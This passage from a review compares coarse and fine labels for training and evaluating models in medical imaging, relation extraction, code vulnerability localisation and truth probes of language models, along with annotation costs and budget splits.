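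*Artificial Intelligence in Dermatopathology*, a review by Abu-Dayeh, Cazzato and Giubellino (2026), describes the same weakness in skin pathology. Models can give high attention to tissue folds and uneven staining, or miss a small area of invasive melanoma. The reviewers think systems tested only on slide labels are more likely to make localisation errors that matter to patients. Cleaning a test set can also hide this problem. When Neto and colleagues prepared slides from an outside collection, they removed those with pen marks, large air bubbles, tissue folds and other large artefacts.

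Coarse labels gave better localisation in *Deep learning inference of cell type-specific gene expression from breast tumor histopathology*, by Wang, Dhruba and colleagues (2026). They trained a model to estimate the proportion of each of nine cell types in a tumour sample. Each training slide had one figure per cell type, which software had calculated from the sample's gene activity. They then applied the model to spots of tissue 55 micrometres across, where a pathologist had recorded which cell types were present.

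Across 6,229 spots, the AUROC was 0.82 for cancer cells, 0.85 for supporting tissue and 0.79 for lymphocytes, a kind of immune cell. HoVer-Net, a model trained on labels for individual cells, scored 0.78, 0.71 and 0.65 on the same spots. The two models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. All the spots came from two tissue samples, so they provide little evidence of how the model would do on other patients.

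The labels in this study were also more informative than a diagnosis, which records only that there is cancer somewhere in the slide. They recorded an amount, which depends on every part of the slide that contains cancer cells. Because the share of cancer cells in a slide is roughly the average of the shares in its patches, averaging the patch predictions is appropriate here, and training encourages every patch prediction to be accurate. The advantage is smaller for rare cells, and Wang and colleagues found that their slide-level estimates were less accurate for the less abundant cell types.

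### Labels from reports and subgroups within a label

Specialists' written reports are the cheapest source of coarse labels in medicine. For *CheXpert*, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) wrote software that searched each report for mentions of 14 observations. The software classified each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, then combined the mentions into one label per observation.

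A label of this kind records what the radiologist wrote, which may not match what the image shows. The radiologist may leave out an old finding because the referring doctor asked about something else, or may mention one visible only on an earlier scan. The software can also misread a sentence. None of these errors affected the head CT experiment, because Teneggi and colleagues computed the scan labels from the neuroradiologists' image labels. They suggest taking scan labels from reports in future, but their results don't show how well this would work. Campanella and colleagues trained on reported diagnoses, and their high AUROCs suggest that training on a very large collection can work despite some such errors.

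A correct label can cover very different cases. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One of their examples is a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped between it and the chest wall. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, and 0.77 for patients without one. Many patients without a drain have not yet been treated, so the model performed worst on the patients who would benefit most from an alarm.

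The overall AUROC hides such gaps because it averages over all positive cases. A model with an AUROC of 0.99 on 95% of the positive cases and 0.5 (chance) on the other 5% still has an overall AUROC of about 0.97.

To discover that a model does worse on some kinds of case, researchers need to know what kind of case each image shows, in addition to where the lesion is. Abu-Dayeh and colleagues describe a model for squamous cell skin cancer whose developers had marked the tumours on their slides. It worked well on moderately and poorly differentiated tumours but had difficulty with well-differentiated ones, whose cells look more like normal skin. Wang and colleagues knew which subtype of breast cancer each case was, and found that their model predicted gene activity less accurately in triple-negative cancer, an aggressive subtype, than in the others.

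### What a few expert marks added

Mixed supervision combines many coarse labels with a few fine ones. Neto and colleagues used it on 10,496 slides of tissue from the colon and rectum. Each slide had one of three labels: no abnormal growth, a low-grade lesion or a high-grade lesion. Pathologists also outlined the relevant regions on 967 of the slides, about 9%.

The network first learned from the outlined slides and then rated the severity of every patch in the rest of the training set. The researchers kept the patches rated most severe, up to 200 per slide. In each later round of training, the network rated these patches again, and the researchers copied the slide's label to the five rated most severe. The final model chose the correct label out of three for 93.4% of 900 test slides. It missed 0.4% of the slides with abnormal growth.

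Neto and colleagues don't report results without the outlines, so it's unclear how much of this accuracy came from the outlines. A smaller version of the collection, with 4,433 slides, 400 of them outlined, gave an accuracy of 89.4%. The larger collection did better, but it had both more slides and more outlines, and either could explain the improvement. The clearest gain was in speed. Keeping only 200 patches per slide cut the training time from around 50 days to around 10 without reducing accuracy.

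Kim and colleagues did vary the number of outlined slides. Their method, rank induction, adds a penalty to the loss when an outlined patch doesn't receive a clearly higher attention score than an unmarked patch in the same slide. A slide with many patches provides up to about a million pairs of outlined and unmarked patches. Slides without outlines contribute only their slide label. The table shows the results on Camelyon16, averaged over ten random splits.

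| Cancer slides with outlines | AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 89 (attention pooling) | 0.741 | 0.146 |
| 9 | 0.782 | 0.070 |
| 18 | 0.807 | 0.070 |
| 89 | 0.839 | 0.050 |

Outlining 18 slides gave about two thirds of the improvement that came from outlining all 89. It also made the results much less dependent on chance. A patch classifier trained on nine outlined slides alone reached an AUROC of only 0.729, so a few outlines helped most when the model could also learn from the slide labels. The outlines didn't need to be precise. When Kim and colleagues widened every outline by five patch widths, the AUROC fell only from 0.839 to 0.823.

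How a model uses the outlines can matter more than how many there are. An earlier method, attention induction, makes the attention on a marked region proportional to its size. With all 89 slides outlined, it reached an AUROC of 0.742, about the same as with no outlines. Kim and colleagues argue that it draws attention to large regions at the expense of small but important ones. Attention induction was also worse at localisation. By the same calculation as before, about 47% of its most heavily weighted patches were inside the tumour, compared with 59% for plain attention pooling and 62% for rank induction. Rank induction's lead grew when the selection included more patches.

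Part of the gain from 0.741 may not come from the outlines. Rank induction also sets small attention weights to zero, so that thousands of them can't outweigh a few large ones. In a separate test with outlines, removing the small weights at the standard setting raised the AUROC from 0.830 to 0.894. Kim and colleagues don't report the effect of this step without outlines, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from each.

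The size of the advantage is also uncertain. The same setting produced 0.894 in that test and 0.839 in the table, which shows how much results can vary between runs. *Data-efficient and weakly supervised computational pathology on whole-slide images* (Lu, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) introduced a rival method, CLAM, which uses pseudo-labels, or fine labels that a model generates for itself. CLAM treats the patches with the most and least attention as positive and negative examples. With 80% of the training slides, one version of CLAM reached 0.847 without any outlines, while rank induction reached 0.786 with them. With all the slides, that version of CLAM fell to 0.794 and rank induction rose to 0.839. On the two easier collections, outlines raised the AUROC only from 0.993 to 0.995 and from 0.864 to 0.875. The case for a few expert marks therefore rests mainly on one difficult collection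 with 49 positive test slides.

### Disagreement between experts and the share of disease

All these studies treat experts' marks as the truth, but experts often disagree. *Unleashing the potential of digital pathology data by training computer-aided diagnosis models* describes agreement between pathologists as generally low and attributes this to varied tissue, subjective judgement and arbitrary choices about which regions to examine closely. In a 2019 experiment that Abu-Dayeh and colleagues review, 11 pathologists classified 100 image sections as melanoma or harmless moles. On average, they matched the reference diagnosis 59% of the time.

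Disagreement between experts limits how well a model can score on localisation. If two experts each outline 100 patches and have 80 in common, their overlap is 80 divided by 120, or 0.67. A model that reproduces the first expert's outline perfectly will therefore score only 0.67 against the second. The second group of radiologists in the study by Saporta and colleagues was useful because it provided a measure of how closely experts agree. Most of the other studies have no such benchmark, so a low overlap in them could come from the model's errors or from an ambiguous boundary.

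After testing their model, Neto and colleagues checked for wrong labels among the 81 of 900 test slides where the model disagreed with the original label. Pathologists reviewed these slides without seeing the earlier results and agreed with the model on 22 of them, which raised its accuracy from 91.0% to 93.4%. They did not review the other 819 slides, where the model and label agreed, so the correction could only raise the measured accuracy. If 3% of the labels on those slides were also wrong, the true accuracy would be about 91% again.

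Disease also tends to be much more common in test sets than in clinics. Between 41% and 49% of the scans in the head CT collections showed bleeding. In one outside collection that Neto and colleagues used, all 100 slides contained high-grade lesions, and in another 230 of 232 did. Their model classified every slide in the first collection correctly, but that collection had no healthy slides on which the model could have raised a false alarm.

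In the main test set, the model misjudged whether there was abnormal growth on about 20 of the 900 slides. About three of these errors were missed lesions, and the other 17 were false alarms. If healthy slides make up 17% of the test set, as they do of the whole collection, there were roughly 150 of them, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 11%. Because disease is so common in the test set, about 98% of the slides that the model flags are abnormal. If only 1% of slides were abnormal and the error rates stayed the same, about 8% of the flagged slides would be abnormal.

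## Text studies that check document labels against marked sentences and words

Text is easier to check than a tissue slide because most readers can tell whether a sentence states a given fact. Coarse labels for text are also plentiful, since databases list millions of facts and any article that names the two people or places in a fact might state it somewhere.

### Database facts as labels for sentences

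In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) trained a classifier without labelling any text by hand. Relation extraction means finding statements of how things are related, such as that a person founded a company or that a city lies in a country. They took 1.8 million facts from Freebase, a public database, and searched Wikipedia for sentences that named both entities in a fact. They used each of these sentences as a training example of the relation, an approach known as distant supervision.

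The bag here is the set of sentences that name the same pair, and each sentence is an instance. A sentence can name a pair without stating the fact, as in Mintz and colleagues' example "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France", which is weak evidence that France contains Nantes. Their classifier combined the features of all the sentences about a pair, so a few misleading ones mattered less. Of the 10,000 facts it extracted, 67.6% were correct.

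Combining sentences also helps when no single one is conclusive. One sentence describes *Saving Private Ryan* as Steven Spielberg's film, which could mean that he wrote or produced it. Another states that he directed it but doesn't identify it as a film, so it could be an organisation. Together they show that he directed the film.

In *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010) sampled 100 sentences for each of three relations and measured how often a sentence did not express the relation in its copied label. In the *New York Times*, the rate was 38% for nationality, 35% for place of birth and 20% for one place containing another, an average of 31%. In Wikipedia, the rates were 20%, 20% and 10%, an average of about 17%, although the paper's text gives 13%. News reports often name a citizen and a country together because the events happened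 there, and they rarely need to mention nationality.

Riedel and colleagues assumed only that at least one sentence about a pair of entities expresses the relation. Their model has a yes-or-no variable for whether each sentence does so. Training rewards the model for turning on at least one variable when the pair has a known relation, and penalises it for each one turned on when the pair is unrelated. Precision on the top 1,000 predictions rose from 87% to 91%, but this score counts a fact as correct even if the model extracted it from the wrong sentence.

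### Positive bags without a positive sentence

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2020) later checked the weaker assumption too, in *Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation*. Their annotators read 9,955 sentences from NYT10, a widely used collection that pairs Freebase facts with *New York Times* articles. Of these, 5,202 sentences (52%) expressed the relation Freebase assigned to them. Of the 3,735 bags, 2,277 contained at least one such sentence. In the other 39%, the fact may well be true, but no sentence states it.

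Other re-annotations of the same articles gave similar results. *Uncover the Ground-Truth Relations in Distant Supervision* (2019) reports that about 36% of the labels on bags with a relation were wrong. Gao, Han and colleagues (2021) found that 31% were wrong in *Manual Evaluation Matters*.

No pooling function can correct for a positive bag that has no positive instance. Max pooling still raises the score of the top sentence in such a bag, so the model learns from a sentence that names the pair without stating the relation. Counts by Zhu and colleagues show that this problem is much worse for some relations than for others.

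| Relation | Sentences that express it | Bags with at least one such sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A person's company | 468 of 591 (79%) | 230 of 278 (83%) |
| A place containing another | 2,754 of 4,475 (62%) | 1,219 of 1,603 (76%) |
| Nationality | 731 of 1,128 (65%) | 320 of 523 (61%) |
| Place of birth | 34 of 383 (9%) | 34 of 256 (13%) |
| A country's capital | 45 of 570 (8%) | 17 of 48 (35%) |

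Journalists often mention a person's company, and the bags that express this relation do so in two sentences on average. Journalists rarely mention where someone was born, and no bag in the sample states a birthplace more than once. The training data for the birthplace label contain about ten sentences that only name a person and a place for every one that states a birthplace.

Zhu and colleagues found 91% of the birthplace labels wrong, while Riedel and colleagues found 35%. In a sample of 100 sentences, chance would typically shift the 35% by only about five points. Both groups used *New York Times* articles, so the gap probably comes from how they chose sentences or how strictly they judged whether a sentence "expresses" a birthplace. The share of wrong labels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule the annotators followed.

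### Facts missing from the database

Negative labels were also unreliable. Freebase is incomplete, so two people or places can be related even if it lists no relation between them. Gao and colleagues had annotators read every positively labelled sentence in the NYT10 test set. They also used a language model to score the sentences labelled as having no relation, and had annotators read the 5,000 that scored highest.

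In this pool of 9,744 sentences, the database labels covered only 34% of the facts that the sentences expressed, and 53% of the pairs had a wrong label. The 53% would probably be lower for the whole test set, because most of the unread sentences are less likely to express a relation. Reading more sentences labelled as negative could only lower the 34%, because any facts found in them would be missing from the database.

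This is the same kind of search as looking for missed failures among runs marked clean. Missing facts also harm training. If a sentence names a founder but its bag is labeled as having no relation, training lowers the score of the wording that the model should learn.

### Names as a shortcut

A model can predict many of the database's labels for a pair of names without reading what a sentence states about them. Gao and colleagues tested BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. Some of its most confident predictions were relations that the database listed but no sentence in the collection expressed. They suggest that BERT had learned shallow cues from the names alone, so they also trained a version with the names hidden.

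Testing on database labels would hide this error. The labels belong to pairs, so a model that recognises a famous founder is marked correct whatever the article says. The same happens with a safety classifier if one user or task accounts for most of the positive labels in both the training and test sets.

The original list of relations allowed another shortcut because it had separate relations for the capitals of different countries' regions. A model could predict the American one whenever a sentence named a US state. Gao and colleagues merged 12 such relations into one. The F1 of a small convolutional network with mean pooling then fell from 38.6% to 35.8%, even though having fewer classes usually makes a task easier.

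They also trained this network on single sentences with copied labels. It reached an F1 of 54.3% on the sentences that people had labelled, but only about 31% on the database labels, where Gao and colleagues scored pairs instead of sentences. In the automatic test, 96% of the sentences had no relation, compared with 32% in the manual one, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of wrong test labels. But wrong test labels can change which model looks best. Zhu and colleagues found that several widely used systems ranked differently on database labels and on human ones.

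### How far annotators agree

Human labels also contain errors. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, two annotators labeled each sentence and a third settled disagreements. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.753, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About half of the answers were "yes", so random guesses would agree about half the time, and this kappa means the annotators agreed on about 88% of the sentences.

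A model that copied the first annotator perfectly would therefore have an F1 of only about 0.88 against the second. The limit is lower for rare failures, because two annotators seldom mark the same rare failure by chance, so the F1 between them is close to kappa. If they reached the same kappa on faults that occur in one sentence in a thousand, a perfect copy of one annotator would score about 0.75 against the other.

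When annotators mark exact words, they can also disagree about where a fault begins and ends. Suppose a false answer gives the illness as "coronary heart disease". One annotator marks all three words and another marks only the last two. They agree about the error, but the overlap between their marks is two thirds. As with outlines on medical images, a model's score on marked words is hard to interpret without knowing how one annotator scores against another.

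### Evidence that runs through a document

Coarse labels work better for film reviews than for birthplaces, because praise or complaint usually appears throughout the text. For example, 70% of the sentences in favourable reviews might be positive, compared with 30% in unfavourable ones. If each sentence is then given its review's label, a perfect sentence classifier has an AUROC of 0.70 against those labels.

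Now suppose one sentence in a 20-sentence document determines the label and the other 19 look like sentences from negative documents. A perfect classifier then has an AUROC of 0.525 on copied labels. Its lead over guessing is an eighth as large, so detecting that lead takes about 64 times as many sentences. Good results on sentence sentiment in reviews are therefore weak evidence that the same method could find one false sentence in a long answer.

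### Vulnerable statements in program code

Program code is a harder test because a few lines can make a whole function unsafe. *Weakly Supervised Vulnerability Localization via Multiple Instance Learning* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each function as a bag and each statement in it as an instance. The training labels record only whether the function is vulnerable.

WAVES scores every statement in a function and copies the function's label to the k highest-scoring ones, with k set to 1, 3 or 5. It trains on these statements, then repeats the process with the new scores. Early on, many of the chosen statements in vulnerable functions are harmless. Similar statements also appear in clean functions, where they always get a negative label, so training gradually lowers their scores. With k at 1, WAVES trains on only the top statement in each function, as max pooling does.

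To test localisation, Gu and colleagues compared functions before and after programmers fixed them, and treated the statements changed by the fix as vulnerable. One collection of functions came from more than 300 projects on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The other, CVEfixes, came from a US government database of vulnerabilities. The witness rates below are rough because the average length includes clean functions. LineVul is an earlier model that uses attention scores to locate faults.

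| | GitHub collection | CVEfixes |
|---|---|---|
| Statements per function | 20 | 72 |
| Vulnerable statements | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Approximate witness rate | 16% | 8% |
| F1 on functions (WAVES) | 0.607 | 0.530 |
| F1 on statements (WAVES) | 0.237 | 0.131 |
| Top-ranked statement is vulnerable (WAVES) | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| Top-ranked statement is vulnerable (LineVul) | 0.5% | 22.1% |
| A vulnerable statement in the top five (WAVES) | 60.9% | 65.0% |

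WAVES located faults better than attention did. On the GitHub collection, LineVul's attention did worse than a random choice, which would be right about 16% of the time in an average function. In a function with 20 statements, three of them vulnerable, five random picks would include a vulnerable one 60% of the time, about the same as WAVES. Random picks would do worse if vulnerable functions are longer than average, but the comparison has no random baseline to check this. On CVEfixes, the same rough calculation gives random picks a success rate of about 8% with one pick and 36% with five, and WAVES clearly did better.

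Its marks would still leave a programmer with a lot to check, because only 18% of the statements it marked as vulnerable in the GitHub collection were vulnerable, and 8% in CVEfixes. The 18% is well above chance, since only about 1 statement in 180 in that test set is vulnerable, counting the clean functions. Gu and colleagues advise programmers to use the ranking instead of the yes-or-no marks.

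On CVEfixes, WAVES was better at ranking statements than at flagging functions, the reverse of the usual pattern. Its F1 for flagging functions was 0.530, the highest of the methods compared, but flagging every function would have given an F1 of 0.55 because 588 of the 1,548 test functions were vulnerable.

The choice of k shows the same conflict. Raising k from 1 to 5 increased the F1 on functions from 0.452 to 0.531, but the share of vulnerable CVEfixes functions whose top-ranked statement was vulnerable fell from 40.6% to 30.3%. A developer with only function labels would have chosen 5 and lost about ten percentage points of localisation accuracy.

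Training on more coarse labels mostly increased how many vulnerable statements passed WAVES's threshold for marking, and improved its ranking of statements less. With a tenth of the GitHub training data, which included about 500 vulnerable functions, WAVES marked 1.4% of the vulnerable statements, and with all the data it marked 33.8%. The top-ranked statement was vulnerable in 23.5% of cases with the smaller training set and 28.3% with the full set.

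### Faults that depend on other lines

Many vulnerable statements look harmless on their own. In one example from Gu and colleagues, a program adds three months of sales. The addition is a fault only because the line first declares the total as a short integer, a type too small for large sums. In another, a program prints the first byte of a block of memory, which is unsafe because it released that block a few lines earlier.

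WAVES can learn such cases because its network reads the whole function before scoring any statement, but the information needed to judge a statement must be inside the function. The network reads at most 512 tokens and discards the rest. Gu and colleagues removed vulnerable functions whose faulty statements all fell after the cut, so the scores don't count those faults as missed, although WAVES would miss them in deployment.

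WAVES flagged 14 of 18 functions with integer overflows but only 12 of 28 that exposed sensitive information. Gu and colleagues suggest that faults with a fixed pattern are easier to detect. Exposure also depends on what the data mean and who may read them, which often isn't clear from the code of one function. These counts are small, and they measure whether WAVES flagged a faulty function, not whether it located the fault.

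The reference marks have a similar weakness, because a programmer may tidy unrelated lines while fixing a fault, and a missing safety check has no line of its own to mark. Some of WAVES's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the reference. No annotators judged the statements independently.

### Truth and falsehood in single tokens

A single token's label depends even more on context. "Latvia" is neither true nor false by itself, but it completes a true claim after "The city of Riga is in". A language model's activations at "Latvia" reflect the words before it, so a probe can use them to judge the claim. But a true and a false statement can both begin with "The city of Riga", so copying each statement's label to all its tokens would give identical activations opposite labels.

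*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) treats each statement as a bag and the activations at each token as an instance. Its probe, sAwMIL, sorts statements into true, false and neither, where "neither" covers claims about invented things, such as a city called Staakess.

The method first trains a linear classifier on the statement labels, assuming that only a few tokens in a positive statement matter. It then gives a positive label to the highest-scoring tokens in positive statements, if they belong to the words that complete the claim, and a negative label to every other token. Finally, it trains an ordinary linear classifier on these token labels. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad supply the position of the completing words, so the labels are not purely coarse.

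They tested the probe on 16 language models and three sets of statements, about cities, medicines and word meanings. They scored its classification of whole statements by the correlation between predicted and correct classes, which is 0 for random guesses and 1 for perfect ones, and reduced the score in proportion to how often the probe declined to answer. The score exceeded 0.7 in 47 of the 48 combinations of model and statement set.

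Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mapped how often each token position received a positive score. Signals of truth and falsehood appeared mostly in the last two tokens, around the end of the claim. However, the map does not measure accuracy against marked words, and the training method had already confined positive labels to the words that complete the claim. The "neither" signal is more informative because it sometimes appeared as soon as an invented name did, even though training had labelled those tokens negative.

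All the statements follow short templates and make a single claim, so the witness rate must be far higher than in a long chatbot answer with one false detail. The probe may have learned the statements' topic as well as whether they are true. A probe trained on statements about cities scored 0.63 on statements about word meanings, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on word meanings. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suspect that the city probes partly respond to geography.

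An informal experiment in 2025 suggests that token labels could help. A researcher had a language model mark the false words in about 100 short answers, then used those labels to train a probe on a small model's activations. On similar questions, the probe mostly picked out the false words, and it classified whole answers better than a probe trained on the averaged activations of more than 600 labelled answers. But the two probes were tested on different answers, and the researcher chose their settings using the test data. The token-trained probe was less reliable in a quick trial on sentences in another format.

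## What annotation costs and how to divide a budget

The choice between 100 finely marked answers and 600 coarsely labelled ones depends on what each kind of label costs. Most published annotation times are for images, and some are estimates rather than measurements.

### Times for coarse, rough and fine labels

In *What's the Point* (2015), Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues compared several kinds of label for PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. They estimated that an image label, which records the kinds of object present, takes 20 seconds, one second for each of the 20 kinds. They also timed online workers who clicked on one object of each kind present or drew a squiggle on it. Including the time to rule out absent objects, points took 22.1 seconds per image and squiggles took 34.9. They estimated 239.7 seconds per image for full outlines, based on another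 project's average of 79 seconds per object.

Points and squiggles lie between coarse and fine labels because they show where an object is but not where it ends. Marking a point adds only about two seconds to labeling an image, because someone who has confirmed that a photograph contains a cat has already found the cat. Similarly, a reviewer who reads an agent's run and labels it faulty usually knows at least one faulty step, but finding all the others takes longer.

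The 12-to-1 ratio between the time for full outlines and the time for image labels depends on the number of classes, because annotators spend nearly all of an image label's 20 seconds ruling out absent objects. With only one kind of object to look for, an image label would take about a second and an outline 79 seconds.

The gap is much larger for tissue slides. In *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images*, Xu, Nasir and colleagues (2026) extracted 5.1 million tiles from 932 slides of pancreatic tumours. They estimated that labelling every tile at 5 seconds each would take over 7,100 hours. Instead, trained staff who weren't pathologists drew a rough outline of the tumour region on each slide, which took about 20 hours in total. The 7,100 hours probably overstates the time needed for fine labels, because neighbouring tiles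 overlapped by half in each direction. Labelling tiles laid edge to edge would have taken about a quarter of the time.

Some of the rough outlines enclosed dead tissue with no recognisable tumour cells. The researchers used the outlines to choose training images for a model that generates synthetic slides, so the study doesn't show how much a classifier would have gained from tile labels. Tile labels might not have been very reliable either. When two pathologists judged whether 140 synthetic tiles showed the intended tumour type, they agreed on 80.7%, a kappa of 0.57. The researchers suspect that isolated tiles lack the context pathologists normally use.

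*EasyLabels* (Fuentes-Hurtado, Kadkhodamohammadi and colleagues, 2019) tested labelling images of keyhole surgery with stripes drawn across the organs and instruments. Stripes took about one-thirteenth of the time of full outlines, and models trained on them reached at least 90% of the accuracy of models trained on outlines. *Semantic segmentation dataset authoring with simplified labels* (Uramoto, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) quotes the times per image from that study, along with times for outlining COVID-19 lesions in CT scans. *Towards Automated Brain Aneurysm Detection in TOF-MRA* measured the aneurysm times below on 14 patients.

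| Images | Rough mark | Full outline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, per image | 22.1 s (points) | 239.7 s | 10.8 |
| Keyhole surgery, per image | 31 s (stripes) | 428 s | 13.8 |
| COVID-19 lesions, per CT slice | 16 s (scribble) | 200 s | 12.5 |
| Brain aneurysms, each | 23 s | 93 s | 4.0 |

Aneurysms are small and compact, which may explain why exact outlines took only four times as much work as rough marks. The same may be true of a single false sentence or faulty command. In the aneurysm study, exact outlines for 38 patients gave slightly higher sensitivity than rough marks. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but one comparison came close (p = 0.054), so a small benefit is possible.

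Fine labels on video take a long time to make because the annotator has to follow each object from frame to frame. In *Developing Clinical Artificial Intelligence for Obstetric Ultrasound*, drawing boxes on a clip of 20 to 30 seconds typically took about 40 minutes. The team therefore drew boxes on only one or two clips per participant and labelled whole frames in the other videos.

### How rarity changes the cost

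Suppose a coarse label takes 1 minute and marking where the failure occurs in a positive bag takes 30. At a prevalence of 1%, a reviewer has to label 100 bags on average to find a positive one, so the search takes 100 minutes and the marking adds 30. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the search takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours (a month of working time), and the marking adds 0.3%. A developer who skips the marking in that case saves half an hour but has no record of where the failure occurred.

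Under the standard assumption, every instance in a negative bag is negative, so annotators don't need to mark instances in those bags. At 1% prevalence, an annotator looking for one positive bag will therefore also produce, on average, 99 fully labelled negative bags.

The calculation reverses when coarse labels are free, as with hospital diagnoses or automatically checked answers, because fine marks then account for nearly all of the cost. The same is largely true when reviewers read only the bags a classifier flags. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer using the classifier from the earlier example would read about 12 flagged runs for each real failure.

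| How the developer finds positive bags | Search per positive | Marks | Marks as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading at random, prevalence 1% | 100 min | 30 min | 23% |
| Reading at random, prevalence 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 min | 30 min | 0.3% |
| Reading flagged runs, prevalence 1 in 10,000 | 12 min | 30 min | 71% |
| Outcomes recorded for free | 0 min | 30 min | 100% |

The search and the marks cost the same when the prevalence equals the ratio of the two times, here 1 in 30.

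One minute is an optimistic estimate for reviewing a long run. To be sure that a 1,000-step run is clean, a reviewer has to check every step, and one who skims will miss failures. If reviewers catch only half of the faulty runs, the review time per positive found doubles.

### Where further marks stopped helping

Bearman and colleagues also compared different kinds of labels, giving each 60 hours of annotation time. They trained a network to outline objects in new photographs and measured its average overlap with the correct outlines. This was 22.1% with 883 fully outlined images, 29.8% with 10,582 image labels, 40.2% with 6,064 images marked with squiggles and 42.9% with 9,576 marked with points. *Instance Segmentation with Point Supervision* (2019) used the same annotation times for a budget of about 8 hours, enough for 1,464 image labels, 1,325 images with points or 122 full outlines,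 and its point-based method also did best.

Without the fixed budget, Bearman and colleagues trained on all 10,582 images. The table shows their accuracy figures and the total annotation time, calculated from their times per image. The models in the first three rows also use a general-purpose object detector, which raises the result for image labels from 29.8% to 32.2%.

| Labels on 10,582 images | Total time | Overlap | Points of overlap gained per extra hour |
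|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | 60 h | 32.2% | – |
| One point per class | 66 h | 42.7% | 1.7 |
| Points, with full outlines on 100 images | 72 h | 53.1% | 1.7 |
| Full outlines on all images | 705 h | 58.3% | 0.008 |

The first 100 outlines improved results about 200 times as much per hour of work as the remaining 10,482. Bearman and colleagues tested no number in between, so the gains may have levelled off anywhere in that range. Collecting a second and third opinion on each point also helped little for the time it took, adding 1.1 points of overlap for about 21 hours of work. The absolute figures come from a 2015 network, and newer models may need fewer labels of either kind.

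*From colouring-in to pointillism* (2022) replaced object outlines with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given point lies on a dog. Collecting 50 points per photograph took about 75 questions at 0.8 seconds each, or 60 seconds, compared with 216 seconds for outlines. A model trained on 50 points per image reached 96% of the performance of one trained on full outlines. In the study's trial with human annotators, however, two or three people answered each question, which would raise the time for 50 points to two to three minutes, most of the time that outlines need.

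An hour of an expert's time also produces different labels from an hour of a layperson's. Uramoto and colleagues simulated teams labelling surgical images, in which medical annotators named every organ and lay annotators could only distinguish tissue, organs, tools and background. Each annotator labelled a quarter of the training data. Adding one medical annotator improved the Dice score by up to 9.3%, and adding three lay annotators improved it by up to 6.9%. On these figures, hiring a lay annotator instead of a medical one is worthwhile only if the lay annotator costs less than about a quarter as much.

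### Training on a few boxes and many diagnoses

Combining points with 100 full outlines is a form of mixed supervision. *Thoracic Disease Identification and Localization with Limited Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to 112,120 chest X-rays. Software had extracted the disease labels from radiologists' reports, and radiologists had drawn boxes around findings on only 880 images (0.8%).

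Li and colleagues' network divides each image into a grid and scores every patch for each disease. For an image with a box, the loss rewards high scores on patches that touch the box and low scores on the rest. For an image with only a disease label, noisy-or pooling turns the patch scores into an image score. They gave each image with a box five times the weight of the others, because the few boxes had too little influence at equal weight.

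Noisy-or pooling multiplies hundreds of numbers, and a computer may round the product to zero. To prevent this, Li and colleagues compressed the patch scores so that one patch could change the product by at most 2%. An image with a single patch that is certainly diseased therefore scores only 0.02, and about 35 such patches are needed to exceed 0.5. Training on a positive label then rewards the model for marking many patches, which suits an enlarged heart better than a small nodule. Using this method for rare, small failures would require another solution to the rounding problem.

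On 12 of 14 diseases, the network had a higher AUROC than an earlier one trained without boxes. For nodules, the AUROC was 0.75, up from 0.67. The boxes can't explain all of the improvements, because they covered only eight diseases and at least four of the improvements were for diseases with no boxes. The networks also differed in design. Kim and colleagues' pathology experiment varied the number of outlined slides, so it is better evidence of what a few fine labels add.

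### When coarse labels are worth buying

If a developer has to pay for both kinds of label, a mixture isn't always best. Xu, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?*, analyse a case where a fine label consists of K numbers, such as separate scores for a response's factuality, safety and clarity. A coarse label is a weighted average of these numbers, and the aim is to predict all K. If the weights are known, the best mixture includes coarse labels only if

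(c_F/c_C) × (σ_F²/σ_C²) × (w₁² + … + w_K²) > K.

Here c_F and c_C are the costs of a fine and a coarse label, σ_F² and σ_C² are the variances of their random errors, and w₁ to w_K are the weights. With five equally weighted scores and equal error variances, the sum of the squared weights is 1/5, so a coarse label must cost less than 1/25 as much as a fine one. Even at 1/100 of the cost, the best plan spends only about 6% of the budget on coarse labels and reaches a given accuracy for about 6% less money. The saving is always below 1/K, which is 20% in this example. If the weights are unknown, coarse labels must be cheaper still.

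This result is much less favourable to coarse labels than the experiments on photographs, partly because an average gives little information about the individual values. A correct negative label gives much more under the standard assumption, since it means that every instance is negative. The theory also assumes a linear model, and its authors tested it only on synthetic data. It applies better to overall quality ratings than to a search for a single fault.

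### Adjusting the split as labels arrive

Gamazo Tejero, Zinkernagel and colleagues (2023), in *Full or Weak annotations?*, let the data determine the split between image labels and full outlines. If C images get a label and S images get outlines, the budget B requires

C + 12S ≤ B,

where 12 is the cost ratio from Bearman and colleagues. The method spends the budget in eight instalments:

1. Annotators label and outline a small initial share of the images.
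2. The program trains many models on random subsets of these annotations, with different numbers of each kind, and measures their accuracy.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to the results. This statistical model predicts the accuracy of combinations that the program hasn't tried and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. It chooses the next instalment by expected improvement in accuracy, annotators supply those labels, and the program returns to step 2.

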